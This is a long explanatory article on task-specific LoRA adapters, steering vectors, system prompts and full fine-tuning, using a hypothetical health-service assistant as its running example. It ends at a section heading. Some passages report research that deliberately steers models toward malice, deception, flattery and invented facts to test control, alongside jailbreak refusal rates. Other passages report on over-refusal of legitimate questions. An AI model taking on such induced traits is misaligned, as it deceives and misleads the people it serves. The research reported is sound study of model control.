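# Task-specific LoRA adapters for controlling language model behaviour: design, routing and trade-offs

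## What an adapter is and how one model can carry several

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes how a language model behaves while keeping the weights of the original model, known as the base model, frozen. Training produces a small extra set of weights, the LoRA adapter, which works together with the base model. Since an adapter is a separate and fairly small file, a developer can train several for the same base model and switch between them while the system is running. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, describe LoRA as the de facto standard among methods that adapt a large model by training only a small number of weights.

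An expert adapter is an adapter trained for one task, context or behaviour, and an adapter library is a set of expert adapters for the same base model. A library also needs a router, which decides which adapter is active at any moment and can be as simple as a fixed rule.

Suppose a health service runs one assistant in three contexts. Members of the public ask about symptoms and appointments, and the assistant should answer plainly and cautiously. Clinicians want technical answers with doses. Staff also use the assistant to summarise patient records, and every summary must follow one fixed format. A good answer in one context can be a bad one in another. The dose range that a hospital pharmacist needs may mislead a worried parent, and a friendly explanation is useless in a records system that needs fixed headings. The service could run three models, or one base model with three adapters.

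### The weights that an adapter works on

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the vector, mostly by multiplying it by weight matrices, which are tables of numbers set during training. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns turns a vector of 4,096 numbers into another of the same length. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

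Li and colleagues describe six such matrices in each layer of GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI. Four (query, key, value and output) belong to attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The other two form a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. For each example, the training program compares the model's predictions with the actual text, calculates which small change to each weight would have improved them (the gradient), and adjusts the weights. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the developer has to store another complete model for each new task. One copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes, according to *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021).

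### The low-rank update

Hu and colleagues proposed LoRA on the strength of a hypothesis: the change that a task requires is much simpler than the matrix it applies to. In mathematical terms the change has a low rank, meaning that a few independent patterns are enough to generate all of its rows. LoRA builds this assumption in. Training looks for two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is the change:

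W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is the original matrix, W′ is the matrix that the adapted model in effect uses, r is the rank and α is a constant that sets the strength of the update. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and an adapter of rank 16, the pieces look like this:

| Matrix | Rows × columns | In the example | Weights | During training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | d_out × d_in | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 | frozen |
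| A | r × d_in | 16 × 4,096 | 65,536 | trained |
| B | d_out × r | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 | trained |

The adapter therefore has r(d_in + d_out) weights for this matrix, or 131,072, which is 0.78% of the original. Doubling the rank doubles that number. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry.

The frozen matrix W still turns the vector x into Wx. On a side branch, A reduces the 4,096 numbers of x to 16 and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, so the adapter can affect this matrix's output only through those 16 numbers. The model then scales the result and adds it to Wx.

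An adapter usually contains a pair of matrices for each of many weight matrices in the model. When Hu and colleagues added rank-4 pairs to the query and value matrices in every layer of GPT-3, the adapter file was about 35 megabytes, one ten-thousandth the size of the full model.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero, W′ equals W, and the model answers exactly as the base model does. Setting both matrices to zero would give the same starting point, but neither could learn, because the gradient for each contains the other as a factor. When only B starts at zero, B changes first, and A begins to learn once B is no longer zero. This initialization is also the default in Hugging Face's widely used software library, according to the company's documentation page *LoRA*.

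Dividing by r keeps the first updates about equally large whatever the rank. The product BA is a sum of r simple pieces, one for each column of B and the matching row of A, and dividing by r turns that sum into an average. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, used α = 32 and found early learning curves so similar across ranks that the researchers worried a bug was making the software ignore the rank setting. The Hugging Face library also offers a version that divides by the square root of r, intended for high ranks.

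An adapter of rank 1 can be enough for some tasks. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 adapters to translate questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64, a difference well within the normal variation between runs. They did not expect such a low rank to work for every task, such as one in a language other than the one the model first learned. Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends on the amount and kind of training data.

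### From bottleneck layers to LoRA

Small add-on modules predate LoRA. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) took the idea from Rebuffi and colleagues (2017) and applied it to Google's language model BERT. They inserted two modules into every layer. Each module compressed its input vector to a small number of values, applied a nonlinear function, expanded the result back to the original size and added it to the input. These modules are called bottleneck adapters because of the compression step. Like LoRA adapters, they had almost no effect on the model at the start of training.

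Adapters were designed to serve a stream of customers, each with a new task, without keeping a full model for each one. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, adapters scored 80.0 on average against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while adding 3.6% new weights per task. Covering the whole collection took 1.3 times the weights of one BERT model, compared with nine times for full fine-tuning.

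Bottleneck adapters slow the model down when it runs, because they add steps that the hardware has to complete in sequence. Hu and colleagues measured the delay on GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3. The two bottleneck designs they tried slowed the model by 21% and 30% when it processed one short text at a time, but by only 2% to 3% when it processed 32 longer texts at once. An assistant that answers people as they type is closer to the first case. LoRA avoids the delay by leaving out the nonlinear function that keeps a bottleneck module from being merged into the model's weights. Its plain matrix product can be added directly to the weight matrix it modifies.

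Researchers have since published dozens of LoRA variants. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 of them in more than 3,000 experiments and concluded that plain LoRA, with well-chosen settings, matches or beats most. Results depended heavily on the settings, most of all on the learning rate, which is the size of each training step. This is a good reason for someone building a first adapter library to start with the 2021 formula and spend their effort tuning it.

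### Added to the weights or kept apart

A developer can run a finished adapter in two ways. One is to calculate W + (α/r)BA once and store the result in place of W, so the model has as many weights as before and runs at the base model's speed. The other is to keep A and B in memory beside W and calculate the side branch for every token. As He and colleagues point out, this adds computation, contrary to a common belief that LoRA adds none.

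Adding the adapter to the weights is reversible. Hu and colleagues describe switching adapters by subtracting BA to recover W, then adding another adapter's product, B′A′. But the model holds only one version of its weights at a time. If a clinician and a member of the public write to the health service in the same second, a model with the clinicians' adapter added in would either answer both as if they were clinicians or make one of them wait. Hu and colleagues listed this as a limitation in 2021. If the adapters are kept separate from the weights, every request uses the same frozen matrices but can have its own adapter in the side branch.

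The second arrangement takes a few lines of code. The developer loads the adapters under separate names, such as "public", "clinician" and "records", and selects one. Hugging Face's guide *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains that activating one adapter disables the others. Permanent addition is simpler for a system with a single fixed task. A system that switches between contexts normally needs to keep its adapters separate, and the effect on memory use and speed depends on the serving software.

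The term "merging" has two meanings. In software documentation, it often means adding one adapter to the base model's weights. Researchers also use it to mean combining several adapters into one fixed update, which blends separately trained behaviours that may interfere with each other.

An adapter library is specific to one base model, because A and B contain only a correction to that model's weights, and the correction's effect depends on those weights. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, measured how far they could compress an adapter before it lost more than a tenth of what fine-tuning had gained. With the same training data, this limit differed substantially between base models, and which of two datasets needed the larger adapter could also change with the model. The health service should therefore expect to retrain and retest all three adapters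 whenever it replaces its base model, even if the new model's matrices have the same shapes.

### Expert adapters and mixture-of-experts models

Expert adapters are different from the "experts" already built into many current language models. In a mixture-of-experts model, the designers replace a layer's feed-forward network with many parallel networks, called experts, and a small trained component sends each token to a few of them. The Qwen3 model that Thinking Machines Lab tested has eight active at a time. These experts are part of the base model and come out of its original training, and none is set aside for a particular group of users, such as clinicians. An expert adapter is trained later, on examples that a developer chose for a purpose, and the developer can unload it to restore the base model.

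The two can occur together. Thinking Machines Lab put a separate pair of LoRA matrices on every expert of the Qwen3 model and divided the rank by eight to keep the proportion of trained weights the same as elsewhere in the network. Such an adapter for the health service's clinicians would contain many small pairs, spread over all the model's internal experts, but would still count as one expert adapter because it has one purpose and the router turns it on or off as a whole. Some hybrid designs also use the mixture-of-experts mechanism to choose among adapters token by token.

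### Behaviour and knowledge

Controlling behaviour here means setting how a model responds, given what it already knows or can read in the prompt. Behaviour includes tone and format, such as presenting doses in a table with the contraindications first. It also includes caution, such as how soon the assistant recommends seeing a doctor or how openly it expresses doubt, and refusal, as when it declines to work out a personal dose for a member of the public. Persona (the role and name the assistant uses) and task procedure (the order of work, such as checking the allergies in a record before listing the medicines) are also part of behaviour. Teaching the model a new dosing guideline is a different aim, because it adds knowledge.

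Adapters can change a very narrow habit. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) deals with the tendency of language models to overuse a rhetorical figure of self-correction, in which a sentence denies one description to offer a better one. A first attempt, which trained the model on preferences between answers, failed. A second trained a rank-32 adapter directly on the plain version in each of 797 pairs of answers, using a model small enough for a single graphics processor. The training overcorrected, making the figure rarer than in human writing. The proposed remedy is to multiply the adapter's contribution by a number below one, though the effect of scaling is not always smooth and needs testing. The experiment was a pilot on one model, but a similar overshoot would matter for a quality like caution, where too much is also a fault.

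A model can look more competent when an adapter has changed only the form of its answers. *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026) describes adapters trained on an engineering course's model answers. The adapted models reliably put their replies under the headings Solution, Method and Teaching Points, and their wording moved closer to the course's own. They could still produce a complete-looking derivation with an algebra mistake in it, and the study warns against reading the improvement as better reasoning. In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a model on interviews to imitate public figures. The model learned how those people talked, but it was less consistent with the facts about them than a model given the interviews in its prompt.

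Adapters can still hold facts. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained them on invented names and telephone numbers. Recall was good for short lists but fell as the list grew, and it fell sooner at low ranks. They concluded that an adapter is rarely enough as the only store of knowledge and recommended using it alongside retrieval, in which the system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) estimated the capacity at 2 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, mostly from tests on a very small model. If that range carries over, the 131,072 weights in the example above could hold between 33 and 56 kilobytes. For the health service, it makes sense to keep current dosing guidance in documents that the assistant looks up and use the clinicians' adapter to control how the answer presents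 it.

Training an adapter for behaviour can also store facts that nobody meant to add. Tan and colleagues hid two-digit secrets in the training examples for a task, and an adapter trained to reproduce the example answers retained 92% of the secret information. If the health service trains an adapter on real patient summaries only to teach the format, the adapter's file may contain pieces of those records.

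## Choosing between a prompt, a steering vector and an adapter

The health service may not need adapters. It could write a system prompt for each of its three contexts, which is a set of instructions that the software places before the user's text. It could also use steering vectors, which shift the numbers the model computes as it generates text. Neither method changes the weights, and a prompt avoids the privacy risk of training on patient records.

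### How the methods differ

A steering vector v is a list of numbers as long as the vector h that the model carries for each token. At a chosen layer, the software adds a multiple of v to h:

h′ = h + βv

The number β sets the strength. Finding v usually takes no training. A developer collects prompts that bring out a behaviour and prompts that bring out its opposite, records h for each group, and subtracts one group's average from the other's.

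Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compared prompting, steering and several kinds of fine-tuning on the basis of published studies. They describe their ratings as only indicative. With cost and access added, the main differences are these:

| | System prompt | Steering vector | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A written instruction, perhaps with a few examples | Ten to a few hundred contrasting examples | Hundreds to thousands of example answers |
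| Reliability | Varies with wording and the order of examples | Varies with the behaviour and the strength | Generally good on inputs like the training examples |
| Precision | Can disturb unrelated abilities | Targets one direction, but can shift others with it | Can change unrelated behaviour |
| Reversibility | Delete the text | Stop adding the vector | Unload the adapter |
| Cost per request | The model processes the instructions each time | Almost nothing | A little extra computation, or none once added to the weights |
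| Access | Any model | The model's internal activations | The weights, or a provider's training service |

Access to the model may settle the choice on its own. A customer of a closed model can always write a prompt, but can train an adapter only if the provider sells that service. Steering requires changing the model's activations while it runs, so in practice it needs open weights (weights that anyone can download).

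Choosing an open-weight model means giving up some capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long these models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. This delay hardly matters for questions about appointments, but it might for difficult clinical ones.

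Prompts are weakest when they must stop a model from being helpful. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) told five models to answer questions in only one subject area, such as medicine, and refuse all others. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 98.9% of the questions within its area but refused only 17.9% of those outside it. The other four models refused between 33% and 66% of the questions outside theirs. A public assistant that must decline to calculate a personal dose has the same problem, because its earlier training favours answering.

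The researchers also strengthened the prompt by running each model with the custom prompt and with a default one, then exaggerating the difference between the two sets of next-token scores. At a moderate setting, Llama-3.1-8B refused 60.6% of off-topic questions, but its acceptance of legitimate ones fell to 72.5%. The method also needs access to the model's scores for every token. The experiment did not include adapters, so it shows a weakness of prompts but not that training would fix it.

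### What an expert persona gains and loses

Many system prompts begin by giving the model a role, such as an experienced pharmacist. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested whether this helps. They tried twelve personas on six models. Eight personas were for kinds of task, such as writing, mathematics and coding, and four were for general attitudes, such as a "safety monitor". Each had versions of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens.

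Adding detail to the persona prompts made the model refuse more harmful requests but also made it worse at recalling facts. On MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the score fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest. On JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers, the long safety-monitor prompt raised refusals from 53.2% to 70.9%, while the shortest version raised them by only 8.9 percentage points.

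Results were mixed on the open-ended questions in MT-Bench, where another model grades answers from 1 to 10. Long personas raised scores by 0.65 points for extracting information from text and 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding and 0.20 for the humanities. Each category has only ten questions, so any one of these differences is weak evidence.

The proposed explanation is that models learn facts in their general training and learn tone, format and refusal later, when developers train them to follow instructions. A persona would then strengthen the later habits and interfere with the earlier knowledge. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. With a mathematician's persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3, when there is only one.

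The damage varied greatly between models. Matched personas lowered Mistral-7B's MMLU score by 1.4 points and Llama-3.1-8B's from 68.4% to 46.3%. On social science questions, Llama scored 21.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four answers. Lost knowledge alone would not push a score below chance, so the persona probably also disturbed how the model chose an answer letter.

This is a reason for the health service to test the clinicians' prompt on questions about doses before adding a flattering job title to it. However, the experiment tested roles, so a plain instruction to put doses in a table may not have the same effect.

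### PRISM: an adapter that switches itself off

Hu, Rostami and Thomason then built a system to keep the benefits of personas and avoid the losses. PRISM (Persona Routing via Intent-based Self-Modeling) trains one LoRA adapter and a gate, which here is a small network that turns the adapter on or off for each question. Its training material comes from the base model itself:

1. The base model writes questions suited to each of the twelve personas.
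2. It answers every question twice, once with the matching persona prompt and once without it.
3. The same model compares the two answers, then compares them again in the opposite order. The persona's answer wins only if the model prefers it both times.
4. The gate learns to predict from the question alone whether the persona's answer won. Its input is the vector for the question's last token after the model's first layer, and its output is a number between 0 and 1. At 0.5 or above, the adapter switches on.
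5. The adapter learns from the winning answers to respond without the persona prompt as the base model did with it.

Comparing two answers in both orders corrects a fault in an earlier version of the method, which graded each answer separately and favoured long ones. In that version, Mistral-7B's grades favoured its mathematician persona in 68 of 100 comparisons. An outside judge scored the model's mathematics at 6.10 with the persona and 9.05 without it.

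The adapter changes only the layers after the first, so a gate that works on the first layer gets the same input whether the adapter is on or off. The system can therefore decide whether to use the adapter before it has any effect.

The last step is context distillation. For a question x, a persona prompt c and a winning answer y, training reduces the quantity

KL( P_base(y | c, x) ‖ P_adapted(y | x) )

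Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two match. The adapter therefore learns from the probabilities that the base model gave to every likely next token, which carry more information than the finished text. On questions where the persona lost, a second term with half the weight keeps the adapted model close to its original answers.

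For Qwen2.5-7B the process produced 600 examples, of which the persona had won 282. Training a rank-16 adapter on them took about 45 minutes on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The model then scored as follows:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Open questions (1–10) | MMLU (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) | Overall (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.56 | 71.7 | 60.3 | 71.8 |
| Matched persona prompts | 7.53 | 69.0 | 67.3 | 72.2 |
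| Ungated adapter | 7.53 | 67.4 | 59.6 | 70.0 |
| Gated adapter (PRISM) | 7.76 | 71.7 | 63.7 | 73.5 |

The gate preserved accuracy by turning the adapter on for only about 6% of the MMLU questions, compared with 73% to 78% of the harmful requests. Without the gate, MMLU accuracy fell by more than four points, with no gain in refusals. An ungated adapter does not always reduce performance, though. Mistral-7B scored 80.5 overall with one, slightly above its base score of 79.9, and 81.5 with the gate.

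Prompting still beat the gated adapter on refusal. On Qwen2.5-7B, the matched prompts scored 67.3% and the gated adapter 63.7%. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting averaged 62.0%, while the gated adapter averaged 52.9% and scored the same as the base model on all three tests. If refusing dangerous requests were the service's only concern, these results would favour a prompt.

The study also omits the most useful comparison, a prompt with its own gate. Its published scores allow a rough estimate of how a system would perform if it used the matched prompt on the refusal tests and no persona elsewhere. Overall scores would be 73.2 for Qwen2.5-7B (against 73.5 with PRISM), 80.2 for Mistral-7B (against 81.5) and 69.3 for Llama-3.1-8B (against 70.3). This system has the advantage of being given the type of request in advance, but that information is available in some deployments, such as a health service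 whose clinicians log in through a separate page. Most of PRISM's gain on Qwen2.5-7B may therefore come from applying the persona selectively, which a prompt can also do.

Other limits affect how far the results carry:

- All five models that received adapters had 7 to 8 billion parameters (weights). The researchers left out the one mixture-of-experts model because fine-tuning it was unstable.
- Two of the five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The gate sent 97.6% and 99.4% of their queries to the unmodified model, so PRISM changed little.
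- The gate's final accuracy was 68.8%. Always leaving the adapter off would have been right for 53% of the training examples.
- The gain on open questions was 0.20 points, while the margins of error on the individual categories ranged from 0.20 to 0.58.
- The safety tests contained only harmful requests. A model that also refused a pharmacist's legitimate question about doses would have lost nothing.

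PRISM's gate would not solve the health service's routing problem either, because it works only from the question. A parent and a pharmacist can ask about the same medicine in the same words and need different answers.

### Which behaviours a steering vector can reach

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours. They built each vector from 200 examples, made by pairing five prompts for the behaviour and five against it with 20 questions, and added it at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts followed a simple pattern that told the model who it was and then asked the question. GPT-4.1 judged from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer showed the intended behaviour:

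| Type of behaviour | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, agreeableness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Flattery, deception, invented facts | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar characters | Pirate, vegan advocate, athlete | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |
| Style and format | Double spacing, capital letters | Mixed | Mixed |

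Steering worked about as well as prompting for general dispositions but much worse for identities that draw on knowledge. The role of a doctor was among the behaviours that lost 40 to 60 points under steering. Formatting results varied by rule, with steering working for double spacing but often doing worse than prompting for writing in capitals. These findings count against using a steering vector for the clinicians' assistant or the fixed record summary.

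Steering also damaged the answers. Their average relevance was 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models (Llama and a GPT-4 model), and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. Overly strong vectors may explain part of this loss. As the steering strength β increased, the intended trait rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. A developer therefore has to find a narrow useful range for each behaviour. The size of the difference between the two groups of examples did not predict success (correlation −0.05), but more examples made stronger steering possible.

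Ostermann and colleagues nevertheless list precision as a strength of steering. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of behaviour, since they cite successes with refusal and flattery, which are dispositions. Bas and Novak tested only one layer of one model, and searching over layers might have improved results in the weaker categories.

Later work mostly agrees with their results. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, a 2026 comparison of behaviours at three levels of detail, reports that prompting was better overall. Steering could match or beat it at the broadest level but fell well behind for more specific behaviours. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) and *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) both note that common steering methods struggle to outperform prompts, and try to improve steering by borrowing from how prompts work.

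Bas and Novak name fine-tuning as a third method in their comparison but publish no scores for it. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) help fill this gap in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, where their comparison included two methods that require fine-tuning. One uses task vectors, each the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's. The other is contrastive weight steering, which also changes the weights. They tried to increase three undesirable traits, a common test of control because the base model rarely shows them.

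On Llama-3.1-8B, task vectors were stronger than ordinary steering on all three traits, scoring 95.6 for malice, 94.5 for invented facts and 89.6 for flattery, against 14.1, 61.5 and 63.9 for steering. On Qwen2.5-7B, task vectors were stronger on malice (74.5 to 8.6), but ordinary steering was stronger on invented facts (89.0 to 74.0) and flattery (90.5 to 60.1). Contrastive weight steering beat ordinary steering on every trait in both models, though only by 91.0 to 90.5 for flattery on Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning could also weaken the model's other abilities. With a task vector for malice, Llama solved 60.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, down from 77.1%, while the steered version solved 75.8%. Contrastive weight steering cut the same score to 36.1% when it made Llama invent facts. Fine-tuning can therefore give stronger control than ordinary steering, but the gain depends on the method,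 and a developer has to measure its effect on the model's other abilities.

### Adapters that act like steering vectors

The two methods are closer than they look. In a rank-1 adapter, B has a single column b and A has a single row a, so the side branch adds

α(a·x)b

to the output for an input vector x. The direction is always b, and the input affects only how far the output moves along it. If a·x were the same for every token, the adapter would add a constant vector, exactly as steering does. Higher ranks allow more directions, but training may not use them.

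Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found adapters that relied almost entirely on one direction. They trained rank-64 adapters on Google's Gemma 3 12B. In one task, they trained the model to choose the riskier or the safer of two options, then tested whether it would describe itself as a risk-taker or as cautious, which no training example had mentioned. In other tasks, the model had to work out the real city behind a code name or the formula behind a set of numbers.

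The researchers took adapters that changed a single layer and recorded the vector each one added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the 40 vectors lay along the same line. When the researchers translated the "safe" direction into the model's vocabulary, the closest words included "cautious" and terms for reduction in several languages. Steering vectors that they trained from scratch matched or outperformed the adapters on these tasks.

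However, vectors extracted from the adapters gave less consistent results on the formula task and generalised less well than the adapters themselves. For the city and formula tasks, the researchers added their trained vectors only at the code name, so the software still had to locate it. The tasks also suited a single vector because each taught one idea. A record summary must put different information under different headings, and adding the same vector throughout is unlikely to produce that.

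In October 2026, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, reported a general method for converting adapters into steering vectors. They treat an adapter's strength s as a dial, with 0 for the base model and 1 for the full adapter. Their steering vector is the rate at which h changes as the dial leaves zero, averaged over many prompts:

v = average of ∂h/∂s at s = 0

This approximation ignores that an adapter's effect may become nonlinear as its strength increases and may depend on the prompt. Kunda and colleagues derived limits on the errors from both omissions and designed a way of combining adapters that keeps these errors small.

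The experiments covered three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language), in every combination, on three small models. Each style had about 10,000 training examples. The converted vectors produced the requested style 46.4% of the time on average, compared with 30.3% for the best existing steering method. The same kinds of adapters, combined and left as weight changes, reached 79.9%. The gap was widest for analogies, where the vectors reached 19.8% and the adapters 74.8%. An analogy has to fit the question, which is hard to achieve with a vector that stays the same for every prompt.

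The steering vectors in that comparison acted on one layer, while the combined adapters acted on all of them. Steering every layer narrowed the gap on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to 81.2% for steering against 92.4% for the adapters. On Mistral-7B it made steering worse, with 35.4% against 78.9%. Converting adapters to vectors also saves no training, because the adapters have to be trained first.

Perin and colleagues turned steering vectors into rank-1 changes to the weights without any training. These edits made Llama-3.1-8B express all three traits more strongly than ordinary steering did, with little loss of general knowledge. A developer who wants a small shift in tone could try such an edit before collecting hundreds of example answers.

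### When an adapter pays for itself

An adapter can also save money by replacing instructions that the model would otherwise process with every request. Suppose the clinicians' prompt has 1,500 tokens and the assistant answers a million requests, for a total of 1.5 billion tokens of instructions. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2.00 per million input tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the instructions would cost $3,000, or 0.3 cents per request.

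The provider can store the results of processing the instructions in a key-value cache and charge less for later requests that begin with the same text. Assuming cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and every request benefits, the million requests cost $300.

The number of requests needed to recover the cost of an adapter is

N = C / s

where C is the cost of making the adapter and s is the saving per request. PRISM's 45-minute training run would cost $1.50 at an assumed price of $2 per hour for the graphics processor. The adapter would then pay for itself after 500 requests without caching, or 5,000 with it. But that run trained a much weaker model than Kimi K3.1 Pro. At a hundred times the price, or $150, the break-even points rise to 50,000 and 500,000 requests, still within the million.

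Including staff time raises the adapter's break-even point. If a clinician spends five minutes checking each of 600 example answers, the work takes 50 hours. At $80 an hour, that adds $4,000 and brings the total to $4,150. The adapter then breaks even after about 1.4 million requests without caching, or 13.8 million with it. A prompt also needs checking, but the service can start with a much smaller set of test questions.

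Hosting can matter more than either. If no provider will run the adapter, the service has to run the model itself. A single graphics processor at $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year, nearly six times the cost of sending the instructions uncached, and a large model needs several. A service that hosts its own model already pays this. At a million requests, then, the main reason to use an adapter has to be better behaviour.

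The health service should begin with three prompts and a set of test questions for each context, then move to a costlier method only where the prompts fail:

| Situation | What to try | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model without a training service | Prompt | The other methods need more access |
| Instructions that change often | Prompt | Staff can edit the text in minutes |
| A general tendency that needs adjusting, such as caution | Prompt, then a steering vector | Steering suits dispositions, and its strength is adjustable |
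| A role that depends on knowledge, such as pharmacist | Prompt with reference documents | Steering handles such roles badly |
| A persona that helps some requests and harms others | A gate on the prompt or on an adapter | Selective use protects factual accuracy |
| A fixed format that the prompt keeps missing | Adapter | Example answers can teach what instructions fail to convey |
| Long, stable instructions on many millions of requests | Adapter | The saving can cover training and checking |

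## Choosing between an adapter and full fine-tuning

If prompts fail and the health service decides to train, it can train adapters or fine-tune the whole model. Adapters take less storage and are easier to switch, so the choice depends on what the service would lose by using them. Published comparisons seem to contradict each other on this point, but most of the disagreement comes from differences in how much data the researchers used and how carefully they tuned the training.

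### What the comparisons found

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA usually fell short of full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. They trained Llama-2-7B using both continued pretraining on large amounts of plain text and instruction tuning on question-answer pairs. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026), adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning in both kinds of training, and rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning.

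Biderman and colleagues also found that capturing 90% of the variance in the weight changes from full fine-tuning would require 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. This is evidence against the low-rank hypothesis behind LoRA, though full fine-tuning may change more than the task requires.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published a result more favourable to adapters. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 on two public datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, and searched for the best learning rate in every setting. It measured loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each correct next token. High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had nearly identical learning curves. Lower ranks followed the same curve for a while and then fell behind, though their loss did not level off at a fixed value. The company has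 a commercial interest in these findings, because it repeats the main ones in *lora primer*, part of the documentation for its own training service.

The sources broadly agree on continued pretraining, because Thinking Machines Lab also expects LoRA to fall behind full fine-tuning when the dataset holds more information than the adapter can store. A rank-256 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimated in *Physics of Language Models* that language models store 2 bits of knowledge per weight, so this adapter could hold 1.4 billion bits. Typical text contributes about 1 bit per token, so a run on several billion tokens would exceed even this large adapter's capacity.

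The studies also agree that rank 256 can be enough for instruction tuning. How well small adapters do on ordinary fine-tuning datasets remains in dispute. Alderete and colleagues cite a stricter 2022 comparison by Chen and colleagues, which used the same training procedure for both methods and repeated each run with 10 to 20 random seeds. LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples.

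A test close to the health service's own case favours small adapters. Baseten, a company that hosts models for customers, trained Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes (*Practical LoRA Research*, 2025). It used between 1,000 and 30,000 examples and had another model grade the notes against five pass-or-fail criteria. Adapters of rank 8 and above did about as well as full fine-tuning at every dataset size, while ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples. However, the grades were low. With 1,000 examples, most versions averaged between 1.7 and 1.8 out of 5, so matching full fine-tuning did not mean that the notes were good.

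### The conditions for parity

Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning if the adapter has enough capacity for the data and covers all the model's layers. The learning rate and batch size also have to suit LoRA.

Hu and colleagues originally put adapters only on the attention matrices, and many developers copied them. Thinking Machines Lab got much better results by putting adapters on the feed-forward networks. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attention-only adapter of rank 256 did worse than a feed-forward adapter of rank 128, although both had about 250 million weights. Adapting both the attention matrices and the feed-forward networks did no better than adapting the feed-forward networks alone.

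Tan and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained adapters to memorise random tokens. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, feed-forward adapters stored 2.27 bits per weight and attention adapters stored 0.53. Their explanation is that a feed-forward adapter changes a token's vector directly, whereas an attention adapter works partly through averages over earlier tokens. Putting adapters on every layer is the safe choice, and the Hugging Face library has a single setting for it.

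The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning (9.8 times in a fit across 14 Llama and Qwen models). For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, the researchers suggest a ratio of about 15, because starting the B matrix at zero weakens LoRA's first steps. They have no good explanation for why the ratio of ten didn't vary with the width of the model, as their theory predicted it would.

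**Batch size.** Training averages the gradient over a batch of examples before each weight update. On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's as the batches grew, and a higher rank did not help. This is probably because LoRA trains a product of two matrices, which responds differently to each update than a single matrix does. Both methods did best with small batches, so LoRA's need for them is a minor drawback. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines Lab experiments recommends batches of fewer than 32 examples.

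### A comparison that turned on the learning rate

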